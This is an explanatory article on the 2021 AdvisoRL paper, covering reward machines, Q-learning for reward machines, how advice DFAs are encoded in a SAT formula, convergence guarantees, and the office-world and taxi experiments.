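# Advice-guided reinforcement learning in non-Markovian environments (Neider and co-authors, 2021)

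## Why use human advice when rewards depend on history?

*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (2021) introduced AdvisoRL, a reinforcement learning algorithm that accepts hints from a person about which behaviours could earn a reward. The hints may be partial, and some may be wrong. Daniel Neider, Jean-Raphaël Gaglione, Ivan Gavran, Ufuk Topcu, Bo Wu and Zhe Xu published the paper in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, the École Polytechnique in France, the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University.

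Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, it looks for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that collects as much reward as possible. The standard methods assume that each reward depends only on the agent's latest step. AdvisoRL is for tasks where the reward also depends on what the agent did earlier.

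### The office world

The paper's running example is a small office drawn as a grid, with some squares marked by letters from a to g. The agent receives a reward of 100 for completing its task, which is to go to b, then d, then c. It loses 50 if it reaches c too early and 10 each time it visits g.

Neider and colleagues model such tasks as a labelled Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, s_I, A, p, R, γ, P, L). S is the finite set of states, here the squares of the grid, and s_I is the square where the agent starts. A is the set of actions, here moves in the four compass directions. p(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so the model can account for the agent occasionally slipping. R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward r received at step i adds γ^i · r to the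 total.

"Labelled" refers to the last two items, P and L. P is a set of high-level events that an expert considers relevant, here {a, b, c, d, e, f, g}. L is a function that returns the set of events occurring in a step, which is called the step's label. A step onto square b has the label {b}, and a step onto an unmarked square has the empty label. An episode therefore produces a sequence of labels and a sequence of rewards, which together form a trace.

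A reward function is Markovian if the reward depends only on the last transition (s, a, s′). In the office world, the reward also depends on earlier steps. For example, the same step onto c earns 100 after b and d, but −50 without them. R therefore takes the whole history of states and actions as its input.

The word "environment" in the paper's title is a little misleading, because only the reward depends on history in the formal model. The agent's next square depends only on its current square and its action, so the dynamics are Markovian. Gavran (2022) says this in a footnote to *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, a doctoral thesis that returns to the same algorithm, and gives it as the reason for keeping the name MDP. A similar difficulty arises when the dynamics depend on history or the agent sees only part of its surroundings, but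 the 2021 paper concentrates on rewards.

### Why ordinary Q-learning fails

Q-learning is one of the standard ways to learn a policy. It keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it updates the entry:

q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max_a′ q(s′, a′))

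The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. While learning, the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring. If the reward is Markovian and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the table converges to values that define an optimal policy.

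In the office world, the table has one entry for stepping onto c from the neighbouring square, but the reward for that step is sometimes 100 and sometimes −50. Suppose the agent arrives too early three times out of four. Ignoring what happens after c, the entry then stays around −12.5, and the agent learns to avoid c even though the reward of 100 is there. Squares along the way have the same problem. On a given square, the right move may be towards b at the start of the episode, towards d once the agent has been to b, and towards c after that, but the table can hold only one best action for the square.

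Including the full history in the state always makes the reward Markovian again, but it makes the number of states very large. With at most one marker on each square, a step has eight possible labels (seven letters and the empty one), so twenty steps allow up to 8^20 label sequences, about 10^18. Many of those are physically impossible, but the count grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Q-learning needs to visit each state many times, and a complete history hardly ever recurs.

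A simpler fix is to add one bit per event, recording whether the agent has encountered it yet. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) used this as a baseline. On a driving task with right-of-way rules, the baseline still earned almost no reward after two million training steps, whereas the paper's own method found optimal policies within 100,000. The bits don't record the order of events, which matters in the office world. An agent that has visited b and then d should head for c, while one that has visited d and then b has to go back to d, yet both have the same two bits set.

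### Reward machines

What the agent needs is a memory that keeps the relevant part of the past and drops the rest. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the reward machine for this purpose. It is a finite-state machine that reads labels one at a time, outputs a reward for each and changes state. (In their general definition the output is itself a reward function; Neider and colleagues use the simple version, in which it is a number.)

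A reward machine is a tuple (V, q_I, 2^P, O, δ, σ). V is a finite set of machine states, and q_I is the initial state. Its inputs are labels, which are the subsets of P, and its outputs are real numbers from a set O. When the machine reads label ℓ in state v, the transition function δ(v, ℓ) gives the next machine state and the output function σ(v, ℓ) gives the reward. The machine encodes the reward function of an MDP if its outputs equal the agent's rewards on every trajectory the agent could take.

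The office world needs four machine states. In q0 the agent has achieved nothing yet. The label b moves the machine from q0 to q1 and d moves it from q1 to q2, each with reward 0. The label c then moves it from q2 to q3 with reward 100. In q0 and q1, c gives a reward of −50 because the agent has come too early. In q0, q1 and q2, g gives a reward of −10 and leaves the state unchanged. If the agent passes through b, g, d and c in that order (ignoring unmarked squares), the machine moves from q0 to q1 at b, stays in q1 at g, moves to q2 at d and ends in q3 at c. The rewards are 0, −10, 0 and 100.

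The square on the grid and the machine state together determine the next reward. The 9 by 12 grid that Xu and colleagues use for their office tasks has 108 squares, so with 4 machine states there are 108 × 4 = 432 combinations, which a table can easily hold.

A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward, and larger ones can express rewards that depend on sequences, loops and conditions. But Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that reward machines, which have finite memory, cannot distinguish histories by an unbounded count, such as how many times an event has occurred.

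A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which AdvisoRL uses to represent its hints, is similar to a reward machine. It too has finitely many states, an initial state and a transition function, but it has a set F of final states instead of outputs. It accepts a sequence if reading the sequence leaves it in a final state, and rejects it otherwise. For example, suppose a DFA has two states, and it moves from the first to the second on reading b and then stays there. If only the second state is final, the DFA accepts exactly the sequences that contain b. For the sequence b, g, d, c, the reward machine produces four numbers, while this DFA produces a single "yes". A DFA can separate promising sequences from hopeless ones, but it cannot express that one outcome is worth 100 and another carries a penalty of 50.

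### Learning with a known machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues also introduced an algorithm called Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). It keeps a separate table q^v for each machine state v, so the office world has four tables.

1. The agent, on square s with the machine in state v, chooses an action a from the table q^v, with the usual occasional random choice.
2. It lands on s′ and detects the label ℓ.
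3. The machine moves to v′ = δ(v, ℓ), and the reward is r = σ(v, ℓ).
4. QRM updates q^v(s, a) with the Q-learning rule, except that the value of the next state comes from the table of the new machine state: r + γ · max_a′ q^v′(s′, a′).
5. For every other machine state, QRM works out which reward and which next state the label would have produced there, and updates that table too.

Step 5 accounts for much of the method's speed. Suppose all entries start at zero, α is 0.5, and the first marked square the agent steps onto is c. The entry for that move falls to −25 in the tables for q0 and q1, but rises to +50 in q2's table, because reaching c from q2 would have earned 100. From one mistake, the agent learns both to avoid c now and that c is worth reaching later. These updates are valid because the machine state doesn't affect how the agent moves around the office, and because Q-learning can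 learn from steps that a different policy chose.

QRM is Q-learning on a larger MDP whose states are pairs of a square and a machine state. The reward in this larger MDP is Markovian, and Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that QRM converges to an optimal policy by showing that each of its updates is a Q-learning update there. In their experiments on four office tasks, QRM quickly found an optimal policy, while plain Q-learning on the same pairs had not found one by the end of training. Both methods had the same memory, so the difference must come from the shared updates.

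### Learning without the machine

QRM needs someone to write down the reward machine. In 2020, Xu and colleagues published an algorithm that removes this requirement, joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP). JIRP starts with a guessed reward machine, the hypothesis machine, and uses it to run an episode of QRM while the agent observes its actual rewards. If these differ from the rewards the hypothesis machine predicts, the trace is a counterexample. JIRP adds the trace to a stored sample, infers the smallest reward machine consistent with every trace in the sample, resets the tables and continues.

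In the office world, JIRP can start from a one-state machine that outputs 0 for everything, as it does in Neider's 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*. The agent wanders onto c and loses 50, so the next machine still has one state but outputs −50 at c. Then the agent happens to visit b, d and c, and receives 100. No single state can output both −50 and 100 for c, so the next hypothesis has two states, and it might switch between them at b. The agent then goes from b straight to c and loses 50, which refutes that hypothesis. The only two-state explanation left is that visiting d changes the reward at c. When the agent goes to d and c without b and loses 50 again, no two-state machine fits, and JIRP moves on to three states. The fourth state becomes necessary only if episodes continue after c.

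The convergence proof depends on always choosing the smallest machine consistent with the sample. The true reward machine is consistent with every trace, so the chosen machine can never be larger than the true one. Each new sample contains the old one, so the hypotheses never shrink, and no rejected hypothesis returns because the counterexample that refuted it stays in the sample. There are only finitely many machines up to a given size over a fixed set of labels and rewards, so the hypothesis must eventually stop changing. Without the size limit, a learner could add a new branch for each new trace, fit everything it had seen and never settle on one machine.

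The last step of the proof shows that the machine JIRP settles on gives the right rewards for every label sequence that can occur. This requires episodes long enough to expose any remaining error. Xu and colleagues prove that 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps are enough, where |M| is the number of states in the MDP and |A| the number in the true machine. For 108 squares and four machine states, that is more than 10^33 steps. Their office experiments still reached optimal policies with episodes of 1,000 steps, so the bound is more useful as proof that some finite length is enough than as a guide to choosing episode length.

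The smallest machine is also hard to find. Deciding whether any machine with at most k states is consistent with a given sample is NP-complete, which Xu and colleagues derive from a 1978 result by E. Mark Gold about automata. One can check a proposed machine quickly, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. Xu and colleagues describe an exact approach that uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a logical formula, but they say it does not scale to large problems. For their experiments they used a faster heuristic that merges states step by step. This heuristic does not guarantee a smallest machine, so the proof of convergence no longer applies, though in practice the policies usually converged.

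Inferring less often also reduces computation time. On the driving task, Gavran reports an average of 3,996 seconds when JIRP could infer a new machine after every episode, and 1,312 seconds when it collected counterexamples for 1,000 episodes at a time. With such large batches, however, the agent spent longer acting on an outdated guess and needed more training steps.

### Between full knowledge and none

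By 2020, some methods assumed that a person could write down the entire reward machine, and others assumed that a person could contribute only the list of relevant events. Neider and colleagues call the first assumption "overly optimistic" and the second "overly pessimistic". Reward functions are hard to specify in full, and a method that has to infer the machine converges more slowly than one that starts with it. An engineer usually has a fair idea of what the task involves but no exact table of rewards. A slide in Neider's 2023 talk places advice between "reward machine is given" and "reward machine is inferred".

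Even a little knowledge can save the agent some work. Someone who knew only that the office task gives no positive reward until the agent has been to b could have ruled out the hypothesis that the reward depends on d alone, and the agent would not have had to lose 50 to learn that it was false.

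## How does AdvisoRL learn from advice and experience?

Like JIRP, AdvisoRL guesses a reward machine, lets the agent act on the guess and revises it when the actual rewards differ from the machine's. Unlike JIRP, it considers only machines that fit the user's advice in addition to the recorded traces.

### What an advice DFA means

The user supplies one or more advice DFAs, which read the same labels as the reward machine. A label sequence that an advice DFA rejects must not end in a positive reward. A sequence that it accepts may end in one, but need not. Neider and colleagues call an advice DFA D compatible with a reward machine A if the following holds for every nonempty label sequence ℓ₁…ℓₖ, where r₁…rₖ are the rewards that A outputs for it:

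if rₖ > 0, then D accepts ℓ₁…ℓₖ.

The condition is only about the last reward in a sequence, but it applies to every sequence, including the beginnings of longer ones. So whenever the agent receives a positive reward, D must accept the sequence up to that point.

In the paper, {b} denotes the DFA meaning "eventually b", and {bd} denotes the DFA meaning "eventually b, later d". {b,d}, with a comma, denotes two separate DFAs, one for each event. In the office world, {b} is compatible with the true reward machine because the only positive reward is the 100 for reaching c after b and d. {a} is incompatible because the agent can earn the 100 without visiting a.

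This kind of advice can rule out positive rewards but cannot require them. A DFA that accepts every sequence is compatible with every reward machine, so it is useless as advice. Even a DFA that accepts exactly the rewarded sequences is compatible with a machine that always outputs 0. Neider and colleagues write that advice can express full information about the reward machine. This is a little too strong, because advice can mark where positive rewards may occur, but not that they do occur or how large they are. They list advice that requires a positive reward as future work.

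If the user supplies several DFAs, a positive reward is allowed only on sequences that all of them accept. Another type of DFA can restrict penalties in the same way, allowing a negative reward only on sequences it accepts. In the office world, a DFA of this type that accepts sequences ending in c or g would rule out penalties on all other sequences. The paper covers only the positive type in detail, to keep the presentation simple.

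Neider and colleagues chose DFAs partly because many engineers know them, and because tools can translate regular expressions and linear temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "eventually b") into DFAs. They also argue that people find it easier to say what an agent must not do than to give exact reward values.

### The algorithm line by line

The numbers below match the lines of the paper's algorithm.

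1. Start with an empty sample X of traces.
2. Choose a first hypothesis machine that is compatible with all the advice DFAs.
3. Create a table of action values for each state of that machine.
4. Repeat lines 5 to 12 for every episode.
5. Run one episode of QRM with the current machine. This updates the tables and returns the labels λ and rewards ρ that the agent observed.
6. Check whether the machine outputs ρ for λ.
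7. If it does not, add the trace (λ, ρ) to X as a counterexample.
8. Check whether the trace is compatible with every advice DFA.
9. Delete each DFA that the trace contradicts.
10. If neither X nor the set of DFAs has changed, go on to the next episode.
11. Otherwise, infer a new machine that is consistent with X and compatible with the remaining DFAs, and that has as few states as possible.
12. Reset the tables, or carry over those that still apply.

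Line 2 is easy to satisfy because a one-state machine that outputs 0 for every label is compatible with any advice. For line 12, Xu and colleagues compare the states of the old and new machines. If an old state and a new state would output the same rewards for every possible continuation, the algorithm copies the old state's table to the new state instead of starting from zero.

A trace that contradicts the advice is always a counterexample too. The current machine is compatible with the advice, so it cannot predict a positive reward on a sequence that one of the DFAs rejects. Each deletion in line 9 therefore comes with a new trace in X.

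AdvisoRL uses the advice only in line 2 and lines 8 to 11, so the advice does not directly affect which action the agent takes. Shielding, a safety method, corrects an agent's behaviour when it violates a rule, but AdvisoRL's agent can still try sequences that are hopeless according to the advice. The advice helps by changing the machine. If the machine has a separate state for "has been to b", the agent gets a separate table for that stage of the task.

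### Turning the search into a logical formula

Line 11 is the difficult step. AdvisoRL uses a SAT solver for it instead of the heuristic from the JIRP experiments. For a fixed number of states n, it writes a formula that some assignment of true/false values satisfies exactly when a suitable machine with n states exists. The formula has four kinds of variable:

- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if the machine moves from state p to state q on label ℓ.
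- o(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs reward r in state p on label ℓ.
- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is in state q after reading λ, where λ is the beginning of a recorded trace.
- y(q, q′) must be true if some label sequence takes the machine to q and the advice DFA to q′. Each DFA has its own set of these variables.

Eight constraints connect them.

| Constraint | Condition | What it enforces |
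|---|---|---|
| (1) | For each p and ℓ, exactly one d(p, ℓ, q) is true | The machine always has one next state |
| (2) | For each p and ℓ, exactly one o(p, ℓ, r) is true | The machine always outputs one reward, from those seen in X |
| (3) | For the empty sequence, x is true only for the initial state | Every recorded trace starts in the initial state |
| (4) | x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) imply x(λℓ, q) | The machine follows its own transitions along each trace |
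| (5) | x(λ, p) implies o(p, ℓ, r), if the trace continues with label ℓ and reward r | The machine reproduces the recorded rewards |
| (6) | y is true for the two initial states | The machine and the DFA start together |
| (7) | y(p, p′) and d(p, ℓ, q) imply y(q, q′), if the DFA moves from p′ to q′ on ℓ | The machine and the DFA read the same labels in step |
| (8) | y(p, p′) implies that o(p, ℓ, r) is false for every r > 0, if ℓ takes the DFA from p′ to a state that is not final | The machine gives no positive reward where the DFA rejects |

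Constraints (1) and (2) describe a reward machine, (3) to (5) make it consistent with the sample, and (6) to (8) make it compatible with one advice DFA. AdvisoRL adds a copy of (6) to (8) for each additional DFA.

Compatibility concerns infinitely many label sequences, but the formula can encode it with one y variable for each pair of states. A four-state machine and the three-state DFA {bd} form at most 12 pairs, so 12 y variables are enough. The recorded traces need more variables. Each new prefix of a trace needs one x variable per machine state, so a trace of 1,000 steps can add about 4,000 variables when n is 4. If advice reduces the number of counterexamples, it also keeps the formula smaller.

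AdvisoRL starts at n = 1 and runs the solver to look for a satisfying assignment. If there is none, it tries n = 2, and so on. The d and o variables that are true in the first solution define the new machine.

By Theorem 1, every solution to the formula for n describes a machine with n states that is consistent with the sample and compatible with the advice, and the formula has a solution whenever such a machine exists. The first solution is therefore a smallest such machine. The theorem assumes that line 9 has already removed any DFA that contradicts the sample.

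### How advice changes the smallest machine

The paper does not give machine sizes for this example task, so the sizes below are calculated from the paper's definitions. The task is to visit b, then d, then b again, then g. Completing it earns a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The agent has succeeded once, so the sample contains the labels b, d, b, g (ignoring unmarked squares) with the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1.

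Without advice, the machine needs only one state, in which it outputs 1 for g and 0 for everything else. This machine explains the trace, but it also predicts a reward for walking straight to g. The advice {g} still allows it, because every sequence ending in g contains g. The advice {b} rules it out, because it would reward g without b. The smallest machine then has two states and switches between them at b.

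With {bd}, the smallest machine has three states. To see why, let v be the state the machine reaches after b, d, b. In v, the machine must output 1 for g. Every sequence that leads to v must therefore already contain a b with a later d, since reading g cannot supply either.

Now compare the machine's states at the start, after b, and after b, d. If two of them were the same, the machine could skip the labels in between and still reach v:

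- If the start and the state after b were the same, d, b would lead to v.
- If the states after b and after b, d were the same, b, b would lead to v.
- If the start and the state after b, d were the same, b alone would lead to v.

None of these shorter sequences contains a b with a later d, so the three states must be different. Three states are enough because the machine moves to its second state at b, then to its third at d, where it outputs 1 for g.

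The same argument gives four states each for {bdb} and {bdbg}. But after b, d, b, the advice {bdb} permits a positive reward for any label, including a, while {bdbg} permits none until the agent reaches g.

The three-state machine for {bd} is still wrong, because it predicts a reward for b, d, g. If the agent tries that sequence and receives 0, the state after b, d can no longer be v, and the smallest machine has four states. Without advice, the same two traces still fit a two-state machine that rewards g whenever the agent has visited b more recently than d. The agent would need further failures to rule out that machine.

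### What happens to wrong advice

Suppose, for the same task, the user wrongly believes the agent must visit b, then d, then c, and supplies {bdc}. The first time the agent completes b, d, b, g without visiting c, it earns a reward on a sequence that the DFA rejects. AdvisoRL then deletes the whole DFA, including the correct requirement that b come before d.

Less advice is lost when the user divides it among several small DFAs. Had the user supplied {bd} and {c}, the same trace would have removed only {c}. Splitting the advice into {b,d,c} would also save the correct parts, but it would lose the information about order. The user can keep both by supplying {b}, {bd} and {bdc} together. While all three remain, they mean the same as {bdc} alone, and if {bdc} is removed, the other two remain. However, this makes the formula longer.

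Neider gives an example of such a deletion in his 2023 talk. One DFA requires B to come immediately after every A, and another requires D to come immediately after every B. The agent then earns a reward for the sequence A, B, C, D, which contradicts the second DFA because C comes between B and D. AdvisoRL deletes the second DFA and keeps the first.

The check in line 8 has to cover every positive reward in the trace, although the paper's formal condition on the sample covers only the final one. Otherwise, a DFA could stay in the set even though an earlier reward contradicts it. No machine of any size would then fit both the DFA and the trace, so the search over n would never end.

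AdvisoRL deletes advice only if it forbids a sequence that the environment rewards. Advice that is too permissive stays in the set and is uninformative but otherwise harmless. Detecting an error can take a long time because, until the agent earns the forbidden reward, every hypothesis predicts no positive reward there. The agent therefore has to find the reward through exploration or while pursuing something else.

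AdvisoRL never restores a deleted DFA, and once it has deleted all of them, it continues as JIRP. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) describes a later variant that requests a replacement from a language model instead.

### The convergence guarantee

Lemma 1 concerns the reward machine. Let |M| be the number of states in the MDP, |A| the number of states in the true reward machine and n_max the number of states in the largest advice DFA. Suppose every episode lasts at least

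m = max{ 2 · |M| · (|A| + 1) · n_max , |M| · (|A| + 1)² }

steps. Then AdvisoRL almost surely learns a machine equivalent to the true one in the limit. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows without end. Theorem 2 adds that, under the same condition, AdvisoRL almost surely converges to an optimal policy.

The proof relies on every mistake having a short witness, which exploration eventually finds. For a wrong advice DFA, a witness is a sequence that the environment rewards and the DFA rejects. Each step of the shortest witness has a combination of the agent's square, the true machine's state and the DFA's state. No combination can occur twice before the last step, because cutting out the steps in between would leave a shorter witness. The length of the shortest witness therefore cannot exceed the number of combinations. The first term in the bound comes from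 this count, but it is somewhat larger because the proof adds an error state to the machine and records whether the last reward was positive.

A wrong hypothesis machine works the same way. The proof tracks the agent's square and the states of both the hypothesis machine and the true machine, which gives the second term.

The agent finds these witnesses because it sometimes acts at random. As Xu and colleagues show for JIRP, every trajectory that is possible within the episode length has a positive chance of occurring in each episode, so over infinitely many episodes the agent almost surely encounters all of them. It therefore eventually detects every wrong DFA, and the set of advice stops changing. Until then, the hypothesis can shrink as well as grow, because deleting advice may make a smaller machine acceptable again. After that, the argument for JIRP applies. The machines never shrink,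 no discarded machine is used again, and their size is bounded, so the hypothesis eventually stops changing. The final machine must give the right rewards, because any remaining error would have a witness that the agent would eventually encounter. QRM then learns an optimal policy for that machine.

For an office with 108 squares and a true machine with four states, the second term is 108 · 5² = 2,700 steps. With the two-state advice {b}, the first term is 2 · 108 · 5 · 2 = 2,160, so m, the larger of the two terms, is 2,700. With the four-state advice {bdc}, the first term is 4,320, so m rises to 4,320, because it can take a longer episode to expose an error in a larger DFA.

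The JIRP bound of more than 10^33 steps is so much larger because Xu and colleagues' proof converts the environment into a deterministic automaton. This automaton may need a state for every set of squares the agent could be on, and there are up to 2^108 such sets. Tracking one square at a time avoids needing this many states. The improvement comes from the proof, not the advice, so it should also apply to JIRP with an exact solver, which is AdvisoRL without advice.

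### Label sequences that cannot occur

Some label sequences are physically impossible. In the office world, for instance, the agent cannot step onto b and then directly onto d if the two squares are not adjacent. Reward machines can differ on such sequences and still give the same rewards in every real episode. AdvisoRL therefore cannot promise to find one particular machine, only one that is equivalent to the true machine on the sequences that can occur. (If every label sequence is possible, the bound falls to max{|M|, 2(|A| + 1) · n_max}, which is 108 steps for the office with either {b} or {bdc}.)

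Sequences that cannot occur in the environment also complicate compatibility. Suppose every path to g passes through b. A one-state machine that rewards every visit to g then gives the right reward in every real episode, and the advice {b} is correct. But constraints (6) to (8) also apply to sequences that reach g without an earlier b, so they rule out the one-state machine and require a second state.

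The extra state leaves the rewards correct but affects the proof, which uses the size of the true machine as an upper limit on the size of the hypothesis. Neider and colleagues note that compatibility has to be restricted to sequences that can occur. Building that restriction into the formula would require tracking the agent's square, and therefore knowing which moves are possible. A Q-learning agent does not know this in advance. The hypothesis still settles without the restriction, because the true machine can always be combined with the surviving DFAs into a machine that fits. But that machine may have more than |A| states, so an episode long enough to expose the last error could in principle exceed m.

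### What the guarantee leaves open

Theorem 2 sets a minimum length for episodes but does not bound how many the agent needs. The proof relies on random exploration, which can have a tiny chance of finding a given route. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time and has four actions, the proof guarantees each action a probability of only 0.1/4 = 0.025 per step. For one particular route of 20 moves, the guaranteed probability is 0.025^20, or about 10^-32 per episode, even if the agent never slips. Learning is usually much faster in practice because many routes produce the same labels and the tables already steer the agent towards some of them.

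The theorem also gives no bound on the solver's running time and no test for whether learning has finished. A thousand episodes without a counterexample may mean that the machine is right or that the agent has not yet tried the sequence that would show it is wrong. The guarantee is also the same for good and bad advice. In the limit, a DFA that accepts everything leads to an optimal policy just as {bdbg} does, so experiments are needed to show how much time good advice saves.

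## How much did advice help in the experiments?

Neider and colleagues tested AdvisoRL on two small grid tasks, one in the office world and one with a taxi. They ran 30 independent simulations for each set of advice, all on a laptop with a 1.8 GHz processor and 32 GB of memory. They measured how many training steps the agent needed to reach an optimal policy, and how long the SAT solver took to infer the reward machines.

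The most informative comparison is between AdvisoRL with and without advice. Without advice, AdvisoRL is the version of JIRP that uses a SAT solver, so any difference in results comes from the advice.

### Two other methods

Neider and colleagues also ran two methods that do not learn a reward machine. In hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL), a high-level controller picks the next event to bring about, such as reaching b, and low-level neural networks choose the moves. Double deep Q-learning (DDQN) replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. In these experiments, the network received the agent's current state and the last 200 labels, so in principle it could work out the order of recent events.

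The paper concludes that AdvisoRL outperformed both, but it shows the comparison only as learning curves. Gavran gives figures for a JIRP experiment on three other office tasks. JIRP converged to an optimal policy within 150,000 training steps. After 400,000 steps, HRL had reached 80% of the optimal median reward, and DDQN was still close to zero.

Beating HRL is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as Neider and colleagues note, HRL may never find an optimal policy, even with the true reward machine. One reason is that each low-level controller is trained to reach a single event. If an office had two squares marked b, a controller that had learned to reach b quickly would go to the nearer one, even if the other was on the way to d.

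Neither HRL nor DDQN can use advice DFAs, so we can learn little from these comparisons about how well AdvisoRL uses its advice. A comparison with QRM running on the true reward machine would have been more useful, because it would have shown how close good advice brings AdvisoRL to the performance of a learner that already knows the machine.

### Results in the office world

The task is to visit b, d, b and g in that order, as in the earlier example of machine sizes. The table shows the results without advice and with four DFAs, each describing a longer part of the task than the one before.

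| Advice | Median training steps | Median inference time (seconds) | Average number of inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454,500 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| {b} | 307,500 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| {bd} | 189,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| {bdb} | 144,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| {bdbg} | 142,500 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With {b} alone, the agent needed 68% of the training steps it needed without advice. With {bdbg}, it needed 31%.

The last part of the advice helps very little. Giving the advice {b} instead of none saves 147,000 training steps, and extending {b} to {bd} saves another 118,500. Extending {bd} to {bdb} saves 45,000, but extending {bdb} to {bdbg} saves only 1,500. The machine sizes calculated earlier help to explain this. After one success, {bdb} and {bdbg} both lead to a four-state machine, which already gives the agent a separate table for each stage of the task. {bdb} doesn't specify which label earns the reward in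 the last stage, but the agent's first success shows that g does. The remaining 1% difference between the two medians may well be noise.

Advice also cannot shorten the search for the first success. Until then, the agent has seen only rewards of 0, so nothing in its tables can guide its actions. This is one reason the agent still needed 142,500 steps even with {bdbg}, which describes the whole task.

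Advice cut total inference time by a factor of about 300, much more than it cut training steps. The average inference took roughly 24 seconds without advice and 0.25 seconds with {bdbg}, so each inference was about 100 times faster, and the solver ran about a third as often. Each inference was probably faster partly because there were fewer counterexamples, and therefore shorter formulas.

However, this saving is relative to an exact solver. The AdvisoRL paper does not test the faster heuristic that Xu and colleagues used for JIRP. That heuristic gives up the convergence guarantee, but it might avoid much of the 149 seconds even without advice. The drop in training steps is therefore stronger evidence that advice helps than the time saved.

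### Naming only the goal

Neider and colleagues also tried {d}, {g} and {b,d,g}, for which they give charts but no table. Surprisingly, {g}, which names only the last square the agent has to visit, increased the inference time compared with no advice, although the agent still needed fewer training steps.

To explain this result, Neider and co-authors suggest that naming the goal without the intermediate steps may be counterproductive, and they observed that AdvisoRL added many traces to the sample. Their explanation is plausible because {g} does not rule out the one-state machine. The agent still has to discover the earlier stages through failures, as it would without advice, and the solver has more constraints to handle.

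Gavran's thesis repeats the result without this explanation and reports only that there is no clear functional connection between the advice and the algorithm's performance. Either way, a user cannot assume that correct advice always saves computation.

### The taxi task

In the second task, a taxi has to carry a passenger from location A to location B on a grid with walls. The taxi starts on a random square other than the four boarding locations, A to D. It can move in four directions, pick up a passenger, or drop one off.

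The labels a, b, c and d mean that the taxi is at A, B, C or D, respectively, and no passenger is standing there. The labels e, f, g and h are for the same four places when the passenger is standing there. A direct trip from A to B produces e when the taxi reaches A, a when the passenger gets in, b when the taxi reaches B, and f when the passenger gets out.

Neider and colleagues tested learning without advice and with each of five DFAs. All five DFAs are correct, but only {a} and {eabf} led to the optimal reward. The paper explains the results for no advice and for {a}. The other entries in the middle column below follow from the definitions.

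| Advice | What the machine must remember before delivery | Optimal reward reached? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No |
| {f} | Nothing, because every delivery produces f anyway | No |
| {e} | The taxi has been at A while the passenger was waiting | No |
| {b} | The taxi has been at B, with or without the passenger on board | No |
| {a} | The taxi has picked up the passenger | Yes |
| {eabf} | The pickup and the stages before and after it | Yes |

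Without advice, the smallest machine gives a reward of 1 for f and then moves to a second state. It predicts every reward correctly, so the agent never finds a counterexample and AdvisoRL never infers another machine. But the machine stays in one state until the passenger has arrived, so the agent uses the same table before and after the pickup. On a square between A and B, the taxi should drive towards A before the pickup and towards B after it, and a single table cannot hold both moves.

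{e} adds a state, but the machine enters it too early. When the taxi reaches A, it should pick up the passenger and then drive away, yet the machine is in the same state for both decisions. With {a}, the machine changes state at the pickup, so the agent has one table for fetching the passenger and another for delivering them. The machine would wrongly stay in the same state if the taxi left the passenger at C, but this does no harm because an optimal policy never leaves the passenger there.

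The failure without advice is consistent with the convergence theorem, which assumes Markovian dynamics. This task violates that assumption because the agent's state includes the taxi's square but not the passenger's location, so whether a drop-off at B delivers the passenger depends on an earlier pickup. If the state included the passenger's location, the theorem would apply and ordinary Q-learning could solve the task.

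Missing information also makes the shared updates that speed up QRM less reliable. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Machines* that an experience may be possible in one machine state but not in another, so sharing it can bias the tables. In the taxi task, for example, a useless drop-off at B before the pickup lowers the value of dropping off at B in the table for the delivery stage. Despite this bias, the agent reached the optimal reward with {a} and {eabf}.

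Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same problem with small machines in a different task. An agent presses a button, which makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and receives a reward of 1 for eating it. It can see only the room it is in. The smallest machine gives 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, which is correct but does not help the agent remember where it has already looked. They instead choose the machine whose states best predict what the agent may observe next. With this method, the agent learned an optimal policy for the cookie task without advice.

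In Gavran's comparison, JIRP's small machines are an advantage if the rewards reveal all the useful structure, while the prediction-based method tends to learn machines that are larger than necessary. If the rewards reveal too little, as in the taxi task, the prediction-based method can still find useful structure, but AdvisoRL depends entirely on the quality of the advice.

The success of {a} also depends on the SAT formula covering label sequences that cannot occur. The taxi cannot deliver the passenger without first producing the label a, so the smaller machine is already consistent with {a} in every real episode. Gavran's later thesis restricts compatibility to sequences that can occur but repeats the taxi results unchanged. Under a strict reading of the new definition, {a} would no longer force the extra state, and the agent would fail as it did without advice.

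### Wrong advice

There is little evidence on how AdvisoRL handles incorrect advice. Neider and colleagues write that it "quickly eliminated the incorrect advice" and converged to an optimal policy. They do not say which DFAs they used as incorrect advice, how long it took to eliminate them or how many extra training steps they caused. The corresponding section of Gavran's thesis does not mention the experiment. Neider repeats on a slide in a 2023 talk that AdvisoRL is robust to incorrect advice, again without numbers.

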